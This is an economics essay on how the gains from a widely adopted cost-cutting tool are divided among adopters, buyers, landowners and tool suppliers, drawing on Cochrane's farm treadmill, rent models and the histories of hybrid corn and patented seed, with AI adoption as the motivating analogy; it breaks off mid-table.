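# Who captures the surplus when every firm adopts the same AI tools

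## The treadmill argument in farming

A tool that lowers the cost of making something creates what economists call a surplus, which is the tool's worth beyond the cost of providing and using it. That surplus may go to the firms that use the tool, their customers, the tool's seller, the workers, or the owners of whatever else production needs. A firm that has the tool to itself can keep much of the surplus as profit. Once its competitors have the same tool, they can undercut it, the price falls, and most of the gain passes to others.

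The best-known account of how this happens comes from farming. In *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958), Willard Cochrane, an agricultural economist at the University of Minnesota, described American farmers as being on a treadmill, because they had to keep adopting new technology just to stay where they were. Levins (2001), in *An Essay on Farm Income*, reports that President Kennedy read the book and made Cochrane his chief agricultural economist because of it.

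Artificial intelligence raises Cochrane's question for a much larger part of the economy. Law firms, insurers and software companies can all buy access to the same few AI models, so when one firm uses a model to cut its costs, its rivals can adopt the same model a month later. If these firms are like wheat farmers, their extra profit will not last. They may not be, since many of them can set their own prices and few sell anything as uniform as wheat.

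### How the cycle works

Cochrane thought that farm output would keep outrunning demand, and he used the treadmill to explain why. He called the opposing belief a myth. Cavin (1958), in *Book Reviews*, summarised it as the belief that farm output, prices and incomes would settle at a desirable level on their own, either as soon as the government left farming alone or after it had helped farmers through the troubles they then faced.

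Thousands of farms grow the same wheat, and none sells enough to move the price, so economists call them price takers. A price taker can earn more only by producing each bushel for less or getting more bushels from the same fields, so a new machine or a better seed is attractive whatever the neighbours are doing. The first farmer to adopt it, whom Cochrane named "Mr. Early Bird", has lower costs and sells at the old price, because one farm's extra output doesn't move the price. Other farmers see the results and follow, total output rises, and the price begins to fall. In Levins's retelling, the average farmer then adopts the technology just to keep the income he already had, and some farmers go out of business.

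Suppose a crop costs $10 a bushel to grow and sells for $10. The cost includes a normal wage for the farmer and a normal return on the money invested in the farm, so a farmer with zero profit earns just enough to carry on. A new tool then cuts the cost to $8 a bushel, including the cost of the tool. Adopters are farms that use the tool, and laggards are farms that have not adopted it by the time the crop's price falls.

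| Stage | Price | Adopter's profit per bushel | Laggard's profit per bushel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One farm adopts | $10 | $2 | $0 |
| About half adopt | $9 | $1 | –$1 |
| Nearly all adopt | $8 | $0 | –$2 |

The adopter's profit shrinks to zero, but at every stage a farmer is $2 a bushel better off with the tool than without it, so the cycle continues after the profit runs out. Farmers as a group made no profit before the tool and make none after it.

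Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. It is 50 per cent when the price is $9 and 100 per cent when the price is $8. If buyers initially bought 1,000 bushels, they save a little over $2,000 at the $8 price, which is the whole surplus.

Cochrane believed that farmers often ended up worse off, rather than merely failing to gain, because demand for food responds little to price. People who already eat enough don't eat much more when bread gets cheaper. Suppose the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent, is 0.2. A price cut from $10 to $8, or 20 per cent, then raises sales by only 4 per cent. But if the tool also raises yields and the harvest is 6 per cent larger, the price has to fall by about 30 per cent for buyers to take all the extra grain, which puts it near $7, below even the adopters'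 costs.

In principle such a price would soon drive enough farms out of business to bring output down again, but in practice this takes years. *Farmers as Price Takers* (Fulton, 2005) points out that the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the quantity of a product or input on offer changes when its price changes by one per cent, is low in farming, especially in the short run. A farmer who has already bought the tractor and planted the field will harvest at almost any price. Meanwhile the poor returns give everyone a reason to look for the next cost-cutting technology, and the cycle begins again.

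### Who leaves

Farms that cannot stay in business at the lower price shut down and the survivors take over their land, leaving fewer, larger farms. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, a chapter in an international assessment of agricultural science, describes the people who drop out as "too poor, too small, too old, too stupid or too ill to adopt". According to the chapter, the farmers who take over the land are usually the ones who collected the early profits.

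For some groups, dropping out was plainly not a personal failing, though that description makes it sound like one. Black farmers fell from 14 per cent of American farm operators in 1920 to 4 per cent in 1969. In *King and Cochrane*, Hutchins and De Marinis (2025) use the treadmill to examine that decline and connect it with discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. A farmer who cannot get a loan cannot buy the machine, however well he understands it, but he still gets the lower price for his crop.

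Early adopters may also leave farming. *The Process of an Innovation Cycle* (Kislev and Shchori-Bachrach, 1973) presents a formal theory of the same cycle, in which skilled and experimenting producers adopt first and the technology then spreads to less skilled ones. If output grows enough to push the price down and remove the profit, the early adopters may be the ones to quit, because their time is worth more elsewhere. In the $10 example, the $8 cost assumes an ordinary wage. A very able farmer who could earn twice that wage in town doesn't cover the value of his own time at a price of $8, and may well sell up and move on to something newer. In Cochrane's account, Mr. Early Bird instead stays and buys out his neighbours. Which outcome occurs depends on what else the able farmer could do.

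### When the government holds up the price

The argument assumes a free market, in which prices can fall and food buyers get the gain. The US government has supported the prices of many crops since the 1930s, and Cochrane came to think that this changed who gained but did little for farmers.

Suppose the government keeps the price at $10 a bushel while the cost falls to $8. Every adopter now makes $2 a bushel, and that profit doesn't shrink as others adopt. Each farmer wants to grow more at that margin, which takes more land. The supply of land is fixed, so farmers bid against one another for it.

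In Levins's example, an acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, which leaves $100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. One farmer offers $10 in rent and expects to keep $90. Another, content with $80, offers $20, a third offers $30, and the bids climb until somebody is willing to farm the acre for $20 and pays the landlord $80. Levins concludes that however large the sum is, the farmer ends up with the least that will stop him from quitting, and the landlord takes the rest. If a new tool cut the cost of growing that acre by $40 and the price of corn didn't change, the same bidding would raise the rent from $80 to $120.

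In economics, rent is any payment to an owner above what is needed to keep an input in use. A remote field that is good only for corn would stay in corn for next to nothing, so almost all of the $80 is rent. Landowners can capture it because land is a scarce complement, an input that producers use together with the tool and whose quantity can hardly grow. By contrast, factories build more tractors when farmers want them, so the price of a tractor stays close to the cost of building one. How much landowners can charge also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers replace one input with another when their relative prices change. If farmers could grow the same crop on half the land by adding fertiliser, they would do so when rents were high, and landlords could not charge much.

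Higher rent soon raises the price of the land itself, because buyers pay more for an asset they expect to earn more. Economists call this capitalisation. In Levins's figures for southwestern Minnesota, an acre rents for $80 and sells for $1,200, fifteen times the rent. At the same multiple, an extra $40 of rent adds $600 to the price, which benefits whoever owns the acre when the tool arrives. A young farmer who buys the acre a year later pays the extra $600 and so gains nothing overall from using the tool.

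Herdt and Cochrane (1966), in *Farm Land Prices and Farm Technological Advance*, put this into a formal model and tested it on American land prices. In the model, a typical farmer expects better technology and price supports to raise the farm's income, and so bids more for land. They concluded that the benefit of technological advance goes to the owner of the land and not to the person who farms it. Levins and Cochrane returned to the argument in *The Treadmill Revisited* (1996).

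For the many farmers who own their land, the distinction between income from farming and income from owning land can seem unimportant. Levins compares them to workers who own all the shares in their company. At first, nobody minds whether the money arrives as wages or dividends. Then the founders retire and keep their shares, or leave them to children who live elsewhere, and the new workers get only wages. Ownership of farmland changed in the same way as farm children moved to town and inherited the fields.

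In this second version, the gain goes to landowners because the price stays up while costs come down, which can happen without government price support. A region that sells into a world market much larger than its own harvest can adopt a new seed throughout and hardly affect the price. Local landowners then capture the gain, while farmers in other regions face a slightly lower world price and have to respond with investments of their own. Fulton describes this contest between regions as one reason prices keep falling.

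### How well the argument holds

Crop prices have fallen, as Cochrane's theory would lead one to expect. Fulton calculates that the inflation-adjusted prices American farmers received between 1913 and 2004 fell by an average of 1.79 per cent a year for corn and 1.64 per cent for wheat. At that rate, corn loses about four fifths of its value over the period. New technology doesn't account for all of the decline. Prices were unusually high during the First World War, and they dropped through the 1920s and 1930s, when, on Fulton's own figures, yields were still roughly flat. He also warns that falling prices need not mean low farm incomes, which also depend on the market for farm labour. In 1958, Cavin similarly thought that Cochrane had overstated the natural instability of farming, and that two world wars, the Depression and long periods of high price supports had caused a good deal of the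 instability.

The claim that farmers lose as a group is less certain than the claim that late adopters lose. In *The Economics of Agricultural R&D*, a review of several decades of work, Alston, Pardey and colleagues show that the result depends on the elasticities of supply and demand and on how the technology cuts costs. If it cuts the cost of every unit by the same amount, producers keep a substantial share of the gain. If it saves most on the units that are most expensive to produce, they can end up worse off. Alston and colleagues found little firm evidence about which kind of saving is more common. They also count landowners as producers, so producers may gain as a group even if working farmers gain nothing.

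Cochrane's own remedy shows how much weight he put on competition among sellers. He wanted to run farming as a public utility or cartel. The Department of Agriculture would set a national sales quota for each main crop, at a level that produced a fair price, and every farmer would receive certificates for a share of it. Selling without a certificate would be illegal. Farmers could trade the certificates, so the plan seems open to the objection Cochrane later raised against price supports. A tradable right to sell at a good price is scarce, like land, so farmers would presumably bid up its price too. The first holders would gain, and later farmers would have to buy certificates at the higher price.

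The 1958 argument also assumes that the tool is cheap. *Recent Cost Increases* (Boutwell and Little, 1975) reports that Cochrane expected the cycle to last as long as new technology was available "on the public account" and farmers could afford to adopt it. By 2001 Levins was describing a farm economy in which private companies develop the technology, and he expected its owners to profit most from it. In the $10 crop example, suppose that only one company sells the tool and that it charges an extra $1.50 for every bushel grown with it. The adopters' cost is then $9.50, and competition brings the price down to the same level. The supplier takes $1.50 of the $2 saving and buyers get 50 cents. Farmers earn nothing extra, but they still have to adopt the tool because without it they would lose 50 cents on every bushel.

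## A model of who gains when costs fall

In Cochrane's first account of the treadmill, food buyers got all the gain from a new tool, while in his later account landowners did. A single supply and demand model can produce both results and the cases in between. It can also produce a case in which buyers gain more than the tool saves, because landowners end up poorer than before.

The idea behind the model appears in Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), which derived the demand for plasterers from the demand for houses. The most a builder will offer for plastering is the price of the finished house less the price of everything else that goes into it. Likewise, if Levins's acre of corn brings in $300 and costs $200 to farm, the most a farmer will offer for use of the land is $100. This assumes a fixed corn price, but that price will probably change once every farmer has a new tool.

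Richard Muth solved for all the prices together in 1964. *Science under Scarcity* (Alston, Norton and Pardey, 1995), a manual for evaluating farm research, sets out his model and its solutions. In the simplest version, many competing farmers grow a crop from land and "everything else" (labour, fuel and machinery). The amount of land is fixed, while everything else is available in any quantity at the going price. A farmer who doubles all inputs doubles the harvest, and competition keeps profit at zero.

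Three numbers then determine who gains: land's share of total cost (s), the elasticity of demand for the crop (η, eta), and the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs (σ, sigma).

### How rent affects the demand for land

When rent rises by 1 per cent, farmers want less land for two reasons. The crop costs s per cent more to grow, so its price rises by s per cent and buyers take ηs per cent less of it. Farmers also use more of everything else on each acre, which cuts the land they need for a given harvest by (1 − s)σ per cent. The total fall in the demand for land is therefore:

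(1 − s)σ + ηs

The British economist John Hicks published a more general version of this expression in 1932. If land is 30 per cent of cost and both elasticities are 0.5, it comes to 0.35 + 0.15, or 0.5. A 10 per cent rise in rent would then cut the land farmers want by 5 per cent. If a new tool instead leads farmers to want 5 per cent fewer acres at the old rent, the rent has to fall by 10 per cent before all the land is in use again.

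The expression shows that making up only a small part of total cost helps an input's suppliers raise its price only when η is larger than σ. Hicks added this condition, which Marshall had left out. If producers can replace the input more easily than buyers can give up the product, a small share of cost is a disadvantage to the suppliers.

### A tool that raises all productivity

Consider a seed that gives a per cent more grain from the same land and the same amount of everything else. At the old rent, each bushel costs a per cent less to grow, so the price falls by a per cent and buyers take ηa per cent more. Each bushel also needs a per cent less land. The demand for land therefore changes by a(η − 1) per cent, and dividing by Hicks's expression gives the change in rent:

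change in rent = a(η − 1) / ((1 − s)σ + ηs)

The price of the crop changes by s times the change in rent, minus a. Both formulas are exact only for very small changes, but they are reasonable approximations for a 10 per cent gain in productivity. With land at 30 per cent of cost and σ at 0.5, such a gain has these effects:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in rent | Change in crop price | Buyers' gain per $100 of crop | Landowners' gain per $100 of crop |
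|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | –10% | –13% | $13.00 | –$3.00 |
| 1 | 0% | –10% | $10.00 | $0 |
| 2 | +10.5% | –6.8% | $6.80 | $3.20 |
| Fixed world price | +33% | 0% | $0 | $10.00 |

The tool saves $10 for every $100 of crop in each row. When demand is inelastic, buyers gain $13, made up of the whole $10 saving plus $3 from landowners. The seed lets farmers grow the same harvest on fewer acres, and buyers don't want enough extra grain to put the spare acres back to work at the old rent. In this row, better technology leaves farming worse off, as Cochrane feared, but the loss falls on landowners, and tenants who own no land earn an ordinary wage before and after.

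The landowner gains only if η is greater than 1. Alston and colleagues explain that when η is exactly 1, buyers spend the same total on the crop however far its price falls, so the amount available to pay for inputs doesn't change. If demand is more elastic, a lower price raises total spending and draws resources into the industry, and if it is less elastic, resources leave.

The right value of η depends on who else has the tool. In *Price Supports Versus an Equilibrium Exchange Rate*, Lopes and Schuh (1976) took the elasticity of American demand for American farm output to be 0.25. For foreign demand they used an estimate of 5.6, because foreign buyers can switch to other countries' crops. Giving foreign demand a weight of one quarter, they reached a tentative combined elasticity of 1.6. In the formula, with the same s and σ as before, a 10 per cent gain in productivity lowers American rents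 by about 18 per cent at an elasticity of 0.25 and raises them by about 7 per cent at 1.6.

The higher figure applies only while farmers abroad don't have the tool. If they adopt it too, American grain no longer takes sales from theirs, and the relevant elasticity is that of world demand for food, which is low. Landowners therefore do best when foreign farmers lack the tool and can lose once everyone has it.

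### A tool that makes one input cheaper

Many tools don't raise the yield of the land. They do a job that labour or fuel used to do, and do it for less. If the price of everything else falls by b per cent, the cost of the crop falls by (1 − s)b per cent at the old rent, and buyers take η times that much more. Farmers also use more of the cheap input and less land for each bushel, which cuts their need for land by σ times the same amount. The result is:

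change in rent = (1 − s)b(η − σ) / ((1 − s)σ + ηs)

If land is half of total cost, σ is 0.5 and the tool makes all other inputs 10 per cent cheaper, it saves 5 per cent of the cost of the crop. If η is 1.5, rent rises by 5 per cent and the crop's price falls by 2.5 per cent, so landowners and buyers each get half of the saving. If η is 0.3, rent falls by 2.5 per cent and the price falls by 6.25 per cent, so buyers gain more than the whole saving.

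Cheaper labour or machinery makes the industry grow, which takes more land, but it also encourages farmers to use the cheaper input in place of land. The landowner now gains if the first effect is stronger, which happens when η is greater than σ. If σ is below 1, this condition is easier to meet than η > 1. With η at 0.8 and σ at 0.5, for example, a better seed lowers rents and cheaper machinery raises them.

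Marshall's plasterers are the limiting case. He supposed that builders couldn't do without them, so σ is zero. If farmers likewise can't substitute anything for land, and the amount of land is fixed, they can't grow more. The harvest and the price stay the same, and the landowner takes the whole saving, however inelastic demand is.

Two tools that save the same amount can push rents in opposite directions. In the earlier case, where both elasticities are 0.5, a seed that saves 10 per cent lowers rent by 10 per cent. With the same elasticities, a cheaper way of hauling grain to market that also saves 10 per cent of the crop's price raises rent by roughly 10 per cent. Hauling can't substitute for land, and each bushel still needs as much land as before. Buyers want more grain at the lower price, so farmers want more land.

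This helps to explain why the review of farm research by Alston, Pardey and their co-authors found that producers might either gain or lose. Hauling saves the same amount on every bushel, while the seed saves most on the bushels that cost most to grow. Alston and colleagues recommend assuming an equal saving when there is no better information, and under that assumption producers as a group always gain. Anyone who uses their method should therefore check whether the tool reduces the need for the scarce input, because the assumption can determine whether producers are found to gain.

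Some tools reduce the need for the scarce input alone. If a new method lets one acre do the work of 1.1 acres and changes nothing else, rent per acre rises only if Hicks's expression is greater than 1. With land at 30 per cent of cost, σ at 0.5 and η at 2, the expression is 0.95, so rent falls slightly even though demand for the crop is fairly elastic. If η is 0.5 instead, rent falls by 10 per cent. Alston and colleagues similarly conclude that a tool biased against an input will probably leave its owners worse off unless demand for the product is very elastic.

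### When labour and machinery are scarce too

Assuming that everything else is available at the going price can overstate landowners' gain. If growing more corn means paying higher wages to bring workers back from town, some of the gain goes to the workers.

In *The Effects of Farm Price Supports on the Returns to Land*, Floyd (1965) used a model of the same kind to calculate what happens to land and labour when the government raises crop prices by 10 per cent without limiting output. His results also apply to a tool that raises productivity by 10 per cent while the crop price stays the same, because in both cases the same inputs bring in 10 per cent more money.

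Lopes and Schuh report that he assumed land was 20 per cent of cost and in fixed supply. Labour and capital together were the other 80 per cent, with an elasticity of supply between 1 and 3, and σ was between 0.5 and 1.5. With these values, returns to land rose by 15 to 32 per cent and farm wages by 5 to 9 per cent. If labour and capital had been available without limit at the old wage, rent would have risen by 50 per cent and wages not at all.

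The 32 per cent figure comes from the case in which labour and capital are easy to attract and can't easily replace land. Land gets its smallest gain, and workers their largest, when labour and capital are slow to arrive and can easily replace land. Landowners gain a larger percentage than workers throughout Floyd's range. But labour and capital together can gain more in dollars, because they make up four times as much of the cost as land does. When wages rise by 9 per cent and rents by 15 per cent, labour and capital receive about $7 of every $10 gained.

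Scarcity doesn't guarantee a gain for workers either. In Muth's model, if neither input is in unlimited supply, a tool that raises all productivity benefits the suppliers of both inputs when η is above 1 and hurts both when η is below 1. A worker who can't easily leave the industry therefore gains or loses under the same conditions as a landowner.

The model covers one industry, so it takes wages and incomes elsewhere as given. That is a poor assumption for a tool that most industries adopt at once.

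### What the tool supplier can charge

The model so far assumes that farmers pay only what the tool costs to provide. A supplier without competitors can charge a fee on top, which leaves less of the saving for everyone else. If the tool makes one input cheaper, the fee makes *b* smaller. If the tool raises all productivity and the fee is *f* per cent of the crop's price, the price falls by only *a* − *f* per cent at the old rent. Farmers still need *a* per cent less land for each bushel, so the numerator of the first formula becomes η(*a* − *f*) − *a*.

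If the supplier charges a 5 per cent fee in the cases in the table, it collects $5 for every $100 of crop. At an elasticity of 2, the price now falls by 5 per cent and rent doesn't change, so the fee takes the landowners' entire gain of $3.20 and $1.80 of the buyers' gain. At an elasticity of 0.5, buyers gain $9.50 and landowners lose $4.50. At a fixed world price, landowners pay the whole fee and keep the other $5 of their gain.

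Farmers can always go back to the old method, which caps the fee. In the example, the crop costs $10 a bushel to grow without the tool and $8 with it, so no farmer will pay more than $2 a bushel for the tool. A rival tool lowers the cap further. If another company's tool brings the cost down to $8.50 and that company charges no more than its own costs, the first supplier can charge at most 50 cents a bushel.

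Moschini, Lapan and Sobolevsky (2000), in *Trading Technology as Well as Final Products*, modelled a company that sells a patented seed to competing farmers who can still buy ordinary seed. They call the innovation nondrastic if competition from ordinary seed makes the company charge less than it otherwise would, and drastic if it doesn't. The company may prefer a low fee even without that competition, because a higher one raises the crop's price and reduces sales.

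For the $8 crop, leaving land aside, assume that the elasticity of demand is constant. At an elasticity of 2, the supplier would like the crop to sell for $16 a bushel, so the cap applies and the fee is $2. At an elasticity of 6, the supplier's best crop price is $9.60, so it would charge $1.60 even without competition from the old method. The cap limits the fee only when the elasticity is below 5.

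The cap can also move as the fee changes. In Moschini and colleagues' model, a higher fee lowers the rent that land earns under the new seed, so farmers plant less of the crop and its price rises. The higher price makes the old seed more profitable, and once the fee is high enough, farmers begin to return to it. The company may still prefer a fee that only some farmers will pay, so a better tool needn't replace the old one completely, even in the long run.

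These fees matter for how economists measure the gains from research. Moschini and Lapan (1997) argue in *Intellectual Property Rights and the Welfare Effects of Agricultural R&D* that the usual assumption of competitive pricing does not hold for patented tools.

### Adopters that set their own prices

Unlike a wheat farmer, a firm with few rivals, or with a product that customers can't easily replace, chooses its own price. A monopolist that adopts a cost-cutting tool will usually lower its price, because each extra sale is now more profitable, but no rival forces it to pass on the whole saving.

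*Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) explains how firms and buyers share the effect of a small change in cost. The paper is about taxes, but a tool that saves a dollar a unit affects a firm's choices in the same way as a tax cut of a dollar a unit. Weyl and Fabinger found that a monopolist gains the full dollar on every unit it already sells. Buyers also gain the amount by which the price falls, so the total gain is more than a dollar a unit. The extra gain exists because the monopolist was selling too little, and the tool leads it to sell more.

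For industries between monopoly and perfect competition, Weyl and Fabinger use a number θ (theta), which is 1 for a monopoly and 0 when competition is perfect. In a standard model with n identical firms selling the same product, θ is 1/n. If pass-through is ρ (rho), each dollar saved is worth ρ to buyers and 1 − (1 − θ)ρ to the firms. Assume that all the inputs are available at fixed prices, and that demand is a straight line, so that each dollar off the price adds the same number of sales. When every firm adopts a tool that saves $2 a unit, the gains on each unit already sold are:

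| Number of firms | Fall in price | Firms' gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| 4 | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Very many | $2.00 | $0 |

With only four firms, buyers already get most of the gain, though the firms still keep a profit that wheat farmers would have lost.

Firms whose products differ can have market power even when there are many of them. θ then depends on where customers go when a firm raises its price. If a law firm raises its fees and loses ten clients, eight of whom hire another law firm and two of whom do without, θ is 0.2. With straight-line demand, cutting every law firm's costs by $2 per unit lowers the price by about $1.67 and raises profit by about 67 cents per unit originally sold, including the profit from extra sales.

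These results depend on demand being a straight line. If the elasticity of demand is 2 at every price, a monopolist lowers its price by $2 for every dollar it saves per unit. Weyl and Fabinger expect pass-through to be high for niche products that some customers value far more than others do, and lower for practical products that save every customer about the same amount of money. A firm can therefore pass on its whole saving and still have market power, so a large price cut isn't proof of strong competition.

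The table also holds the number of firms fixed. Higher profits attract new firms, which can buy the same tool, and each one lowers the price further. The existing firms keep their gain only if something keeps newcomers out, such as a licence, a trusted name or customers who find it expensive to switch. These barriers have the same effect as a fixed supply of land. An investor who buys such a firm after the tool arrives will pay more for it, just as the young farmer in Minnesota pays more for his acre, so most of the gain will stay with the previous owner.

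## Hybrid corn and patented seed

American farmers have adopted two major improvements in seed over the past century. From the 1930s, dozens of companies competed to sell them hybrid corn, and many bred it from plants that public researchers gave away. Since 1996, far fewer companies have sold them genetically engineered seed under patents. Comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of how competition among tool suppliers changes the division of the surplus.

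### Why farmers buy hybrid seed every year

A breeder makes a hybrid by fertilising corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and then crossing two of the resulting lines. These inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated ones restores vigour. Some crosses yield more than ordinary open-pollinated corn, which the wind pollinates.

The geneticist George Shull suggested crossing inbred corn plants in 1908. According to Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the method looked too expensive to sell, because the seed had to grow on weak inbred plants that produced little of it. In 1918 Donald Jones, of Connecticut's agricultural experiment station, proposed crossing two hybrids instead, so that the seed would grow on vigorous plants.

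A farmer can't keep hybrid corn's yield advantage by saving part of his harvest for seed, because the next generation reshuffles the genes and yields less. Berlan and Lewontin (1986) calculated what this is worth to the seller in *The political economy of hybrid corn*, an essay by an economist and a geneticist in a Marxist journal. In their example, a farmer harvests 40 bushels an acre and would lose 20 per cent, or 8 bushels, by planting his own hybrid grain. A bushel of seed plants seven acres, so he would lose 56 bushels of corn for each bushel of his own seed he planted. He should therefore be willing to pay up to the value of 56 bushels of grain for a bushel of fresh seed, whatever it costs to produce.

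A farmer can also go back to open-pollinated corn, which sets a similar limit on what he would pay for hybrid seed. If hybrids yield 15 to 20 per cent more, he gains 6 to 8 bushels an acre, or 42 to 56 bushels of corn for each bushel of seed.

Breeders saw the commercial appeal early. Jones and Edward East, who had arrived at the hybrid method independently of Shull, wrote that a seedsman could now "gain the full benefit" of a new variety. Berlan and Lewontin think this explains why researchers stopped trying to improve corn by selecting the best open-pollinated plants. Farmers could have replanted seed from those plants indefinitely, so there would have been little to sell them.

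### How the seed spread

In 1926 Henry A. Wallace, an Iowa farm journalist who later became Secretary of Agriculture, founded the first company devoted to hybrid seed. The company had its first lasting success in 1931. Two years later the public experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana began distributing their own hybrids in commercial quantities. Hybrids' share of Iowa's corn acreage rose from 6 per cent in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

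The rapid spread of hybrid corn caught the attention of Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, he sent his assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers around Scranton and Grand Junction. Farmers usually first heard of the seed from salesmen, and neighbours persuaded them to try it. Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* dates the first commercial hybrids to about 1927 and near-universal use in Iowa to a little over ten years later.

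But farmers were cautious. Using Ryan's data, Griliches (1960) pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost none of them planted all their corn with hybrid seed the first time they tried it. Even Cochrane's Mr. Early Bird probably missed some of the early profit, since he was growing the old corn on most of his land.

To compare regions, Griliches fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of corn acreage under hybrids in 31 states:

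P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the hybrid share in year t, K is the ceiling at which it levels off, b is the speed of adoption and a fixes the date. Growth in any year depends on how many farmers already use the seed and how many are left to convert, so it is slow at both ends and fast in the middle. With b at 1, the share of the ceiling goes from 12 to 27, 50, 73 and 88 per cent in successive years. These are the results for four states:

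| State | Year hybrids reached a tenth of their ceiling | Years from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling | Ceiling, share of corn acreage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 4 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940 | 10 | 94% |
| Mississippi | 1945 | 12 | 60% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 9 | 80% |

Griliches attributed most of these differences to profit. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre where yields were already high, and farmers with more acres of corn gained more in total. Differences between states in yields before hybrids and in corn acres per farm accounted for about two thirds of the variation in speed and about 70 per cent of the variation in ceilings.

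When he tried to predict adoption in Kansas from recent corn prices, seed prices and yield gains, these short-run changes in profit explained very little of it, and a simple time trend explained almost all of it. He took this as evidence against Cochrane's earlier argument that farmers take up technology in jumps when prices are high. The result fits the treadmill itself rather well, though, since in the $10 crop example the gain from adopting is the same whatever the price.

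The dates also show that some farmers adopted late because they had no suitable seed. Breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each climate, and seed companies went first to the places where they expected to sell the most. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids until the mid-1940s, so a Georgia farmer who sold corn in 1940 was competing with Iowa's bigger harvests without comparable seed. Griliches warned that delays like this could widen the income gap between rich and poor farming regions.

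### What the seed companies charged

Farmers in the early decades paid far less for hybrid seed than it was worth to them. Griliches estimated that Kansas growers earned 300 to 1,000 per cent on the extra money they spent on it. If each extra dollar returned $3 to $10, the extra seed bill took between a tenth and a third of the value of the additional corn. Part of that bill covered the cost of growing the seed, so the suppliers' share of the surplus was smaller still.

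He also found that hybrid seed sold for about the same price across the country, although an Iowa farmer got many more bushels from it than a Mississippi farmer did. A company without rivals would have wanted to charge more in Iowa. One would expect a uniform price if companies were competing and the price was close to cost.

Many producers sold hybrid corn seed. In one district of the official Iowa yield trials, 5 producers entered hybrids in 1935, 27 in 1938 and 50 in 1941. Newcomers didn't have to do all the breeding themselves, because the experiment stations supplied inbred lines and sometimes finished hybrids. Hybrids from the public stations cost about $2 a bushel less than private ones, so farmers had an alternative if a private company charged too much. Entry was harder in some places, because a few experiment stations shared their lines only with favoured producers and some states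 used their police powers to keep out large seed companies from elsewhere.

Berlan and Lewontin describe a much less competitive market. They report that Wallace sold his first hybrid seed in 1924 at $1 a pound, and that one acre of it brought in about $840 and probably cost less than $100 to grow. He had taken both parent lines from public breeding programmes. By 1986 a bushel of seed corn sold for $70 to $80 and cost about $15 to produce.

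Only part of that gap is profit. The rest pays for research, field trials, advertising and a sales force. Berlan and Lewontin regard this spending as a way of keeping newcomers out, though the research and field trials do give farmers better seed. But a price five times the cost of production suggests that the industry had become much less competitive than it was in the 1940s.

### What the corn gain was worth

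In a 1958 article, Griliches valued hybrid corn by estimating what the country would lose without it. As Alston and colleagues describe it, he started from the formula kPQ, where P is the price of corn, Q is the quantity grown and k is the saving as a share of the price. Suppose that hybrids yield 15 per cent more, and that the whole crop is hybrid and worth $4 billion. Without hybrids, the same land, labour and machinery would produce about 13 per cent less, so the gain is about 13 per cent of $4 billion, or $520 million a year.

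Griliches then adjusted this for elasticities, using two extreme cases for the supply of corn. If farmers can grow more or less corn at a constant cost per bushel, losing hybrids raises the price by 13 per cent. Buyers cut back a little, and the loss is kPQ(1 − kη/2), where η is the elasticity of demand. If farmers instead keep the same inputs in corn whatever the price, the harvest shrinks by 13 per cent and the loss is kPQ(1 + k/2η). With η at 0.5, the two losses are $503 million and $588 million. Griliches used the more cautious assumption of constant cost.

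He next compared the gains with the cost of public and private research on hybrids, which had reached $131 million by 1955, including interest at 10 per cent a year. He added interest to the past gains too and treated the total as a fund that would pay 10 per cent for ever, or $654 million a year. Expected future gains added $248 million a year. The sum of $902 million is 689 per cent of the research cost, which is the study's famous "700 per cent" return.

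That figure is easy to misread as the yearly interest on money put into research. The internal rate of return, the interest rate at which the costs and gains balance, was between 35 and 40 per cent, about average for farm research. *Recalibrating the reported returns to agricultural R&D* gives a median of 37.5 per cent across 2,627 published estimates, and adds that Griliches doubted the usefulness of the internal rate.

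Errors in k matter much more than errors in the elasticities, because halving the yield gain halves the total. Berlan and Lewontin dispute the yield gain used in the estimate. The only early trials they accept as careful, from Iowa, showed hybrids yielding 7 to 11 per cent more. They also note that yields of wheat, which had no hybrids, grew by 4.4 per cent a year between 1937 and 1945, while corn yields grew by 2.8 per cent.

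The wheat comparison is weak. It covers only eight years, so weather in the first or last years could account for much of the result, and it can't show how corn would have done without hybrids. The doubts about the size of the gain are harder to dismiss. Griliches's thesis used three sets of data on how much better hybrids yielded, and he found no relationship among them. Breeders had also neglected selecting open-pollinated corn, so nobody knows how much of the improvement would have come without hybrids.

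The total gain, whatever its correct size, doesn't show who received it. If the cost of growing a bushel of corn doesn't change with output, competition passes the whole saving to buyers, but that result follows from the assumption, not from evidence about prices. Alston and colleagues tabulate other assumptions, which give very different answers. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 1, producers get a third of the gain if the seed saves the same amount on every bushel. If it saves most on the bushels that are most expensive to grow, buyers gain twice the total and producers lose an amount equal to the total.

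The calculation does not count seed companies separately. Berlan and Lewontin quote Griliches as saying that the industry made no abnormal profits in the long run. If he was right, leaving the companies out had little effect on the result.

### What changes when a patent protects the seed

Genetically engineered seed made that assumption much harder to defend. Cotton and soybean farmers can replant their own harvest without the sharp loss of yield that hybrids suffer, so seed companies rely on patents to stop farmers from replanting the engineered seed and rivals from copying it.

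Moschini and Lapan showed what goes wrong when the usual method is applied to such a tool. The method compares the crop market before and after the tool arrives, and assumes the seed sells for what it costs to make. In the earlier example, the crop costs $10 a bushel with the old seed and $8 with the new one. Buyers take 1,000 bushels at $10, and demand is a straight line with an elasticity of 2 at that price. The supplier may sell the seed at cost or charge a fee of $1.50 for each bushel of crop.

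| | Seed sold at cost | Seed sold with a $1.50 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Crop price | $8.00 | $9.50 |
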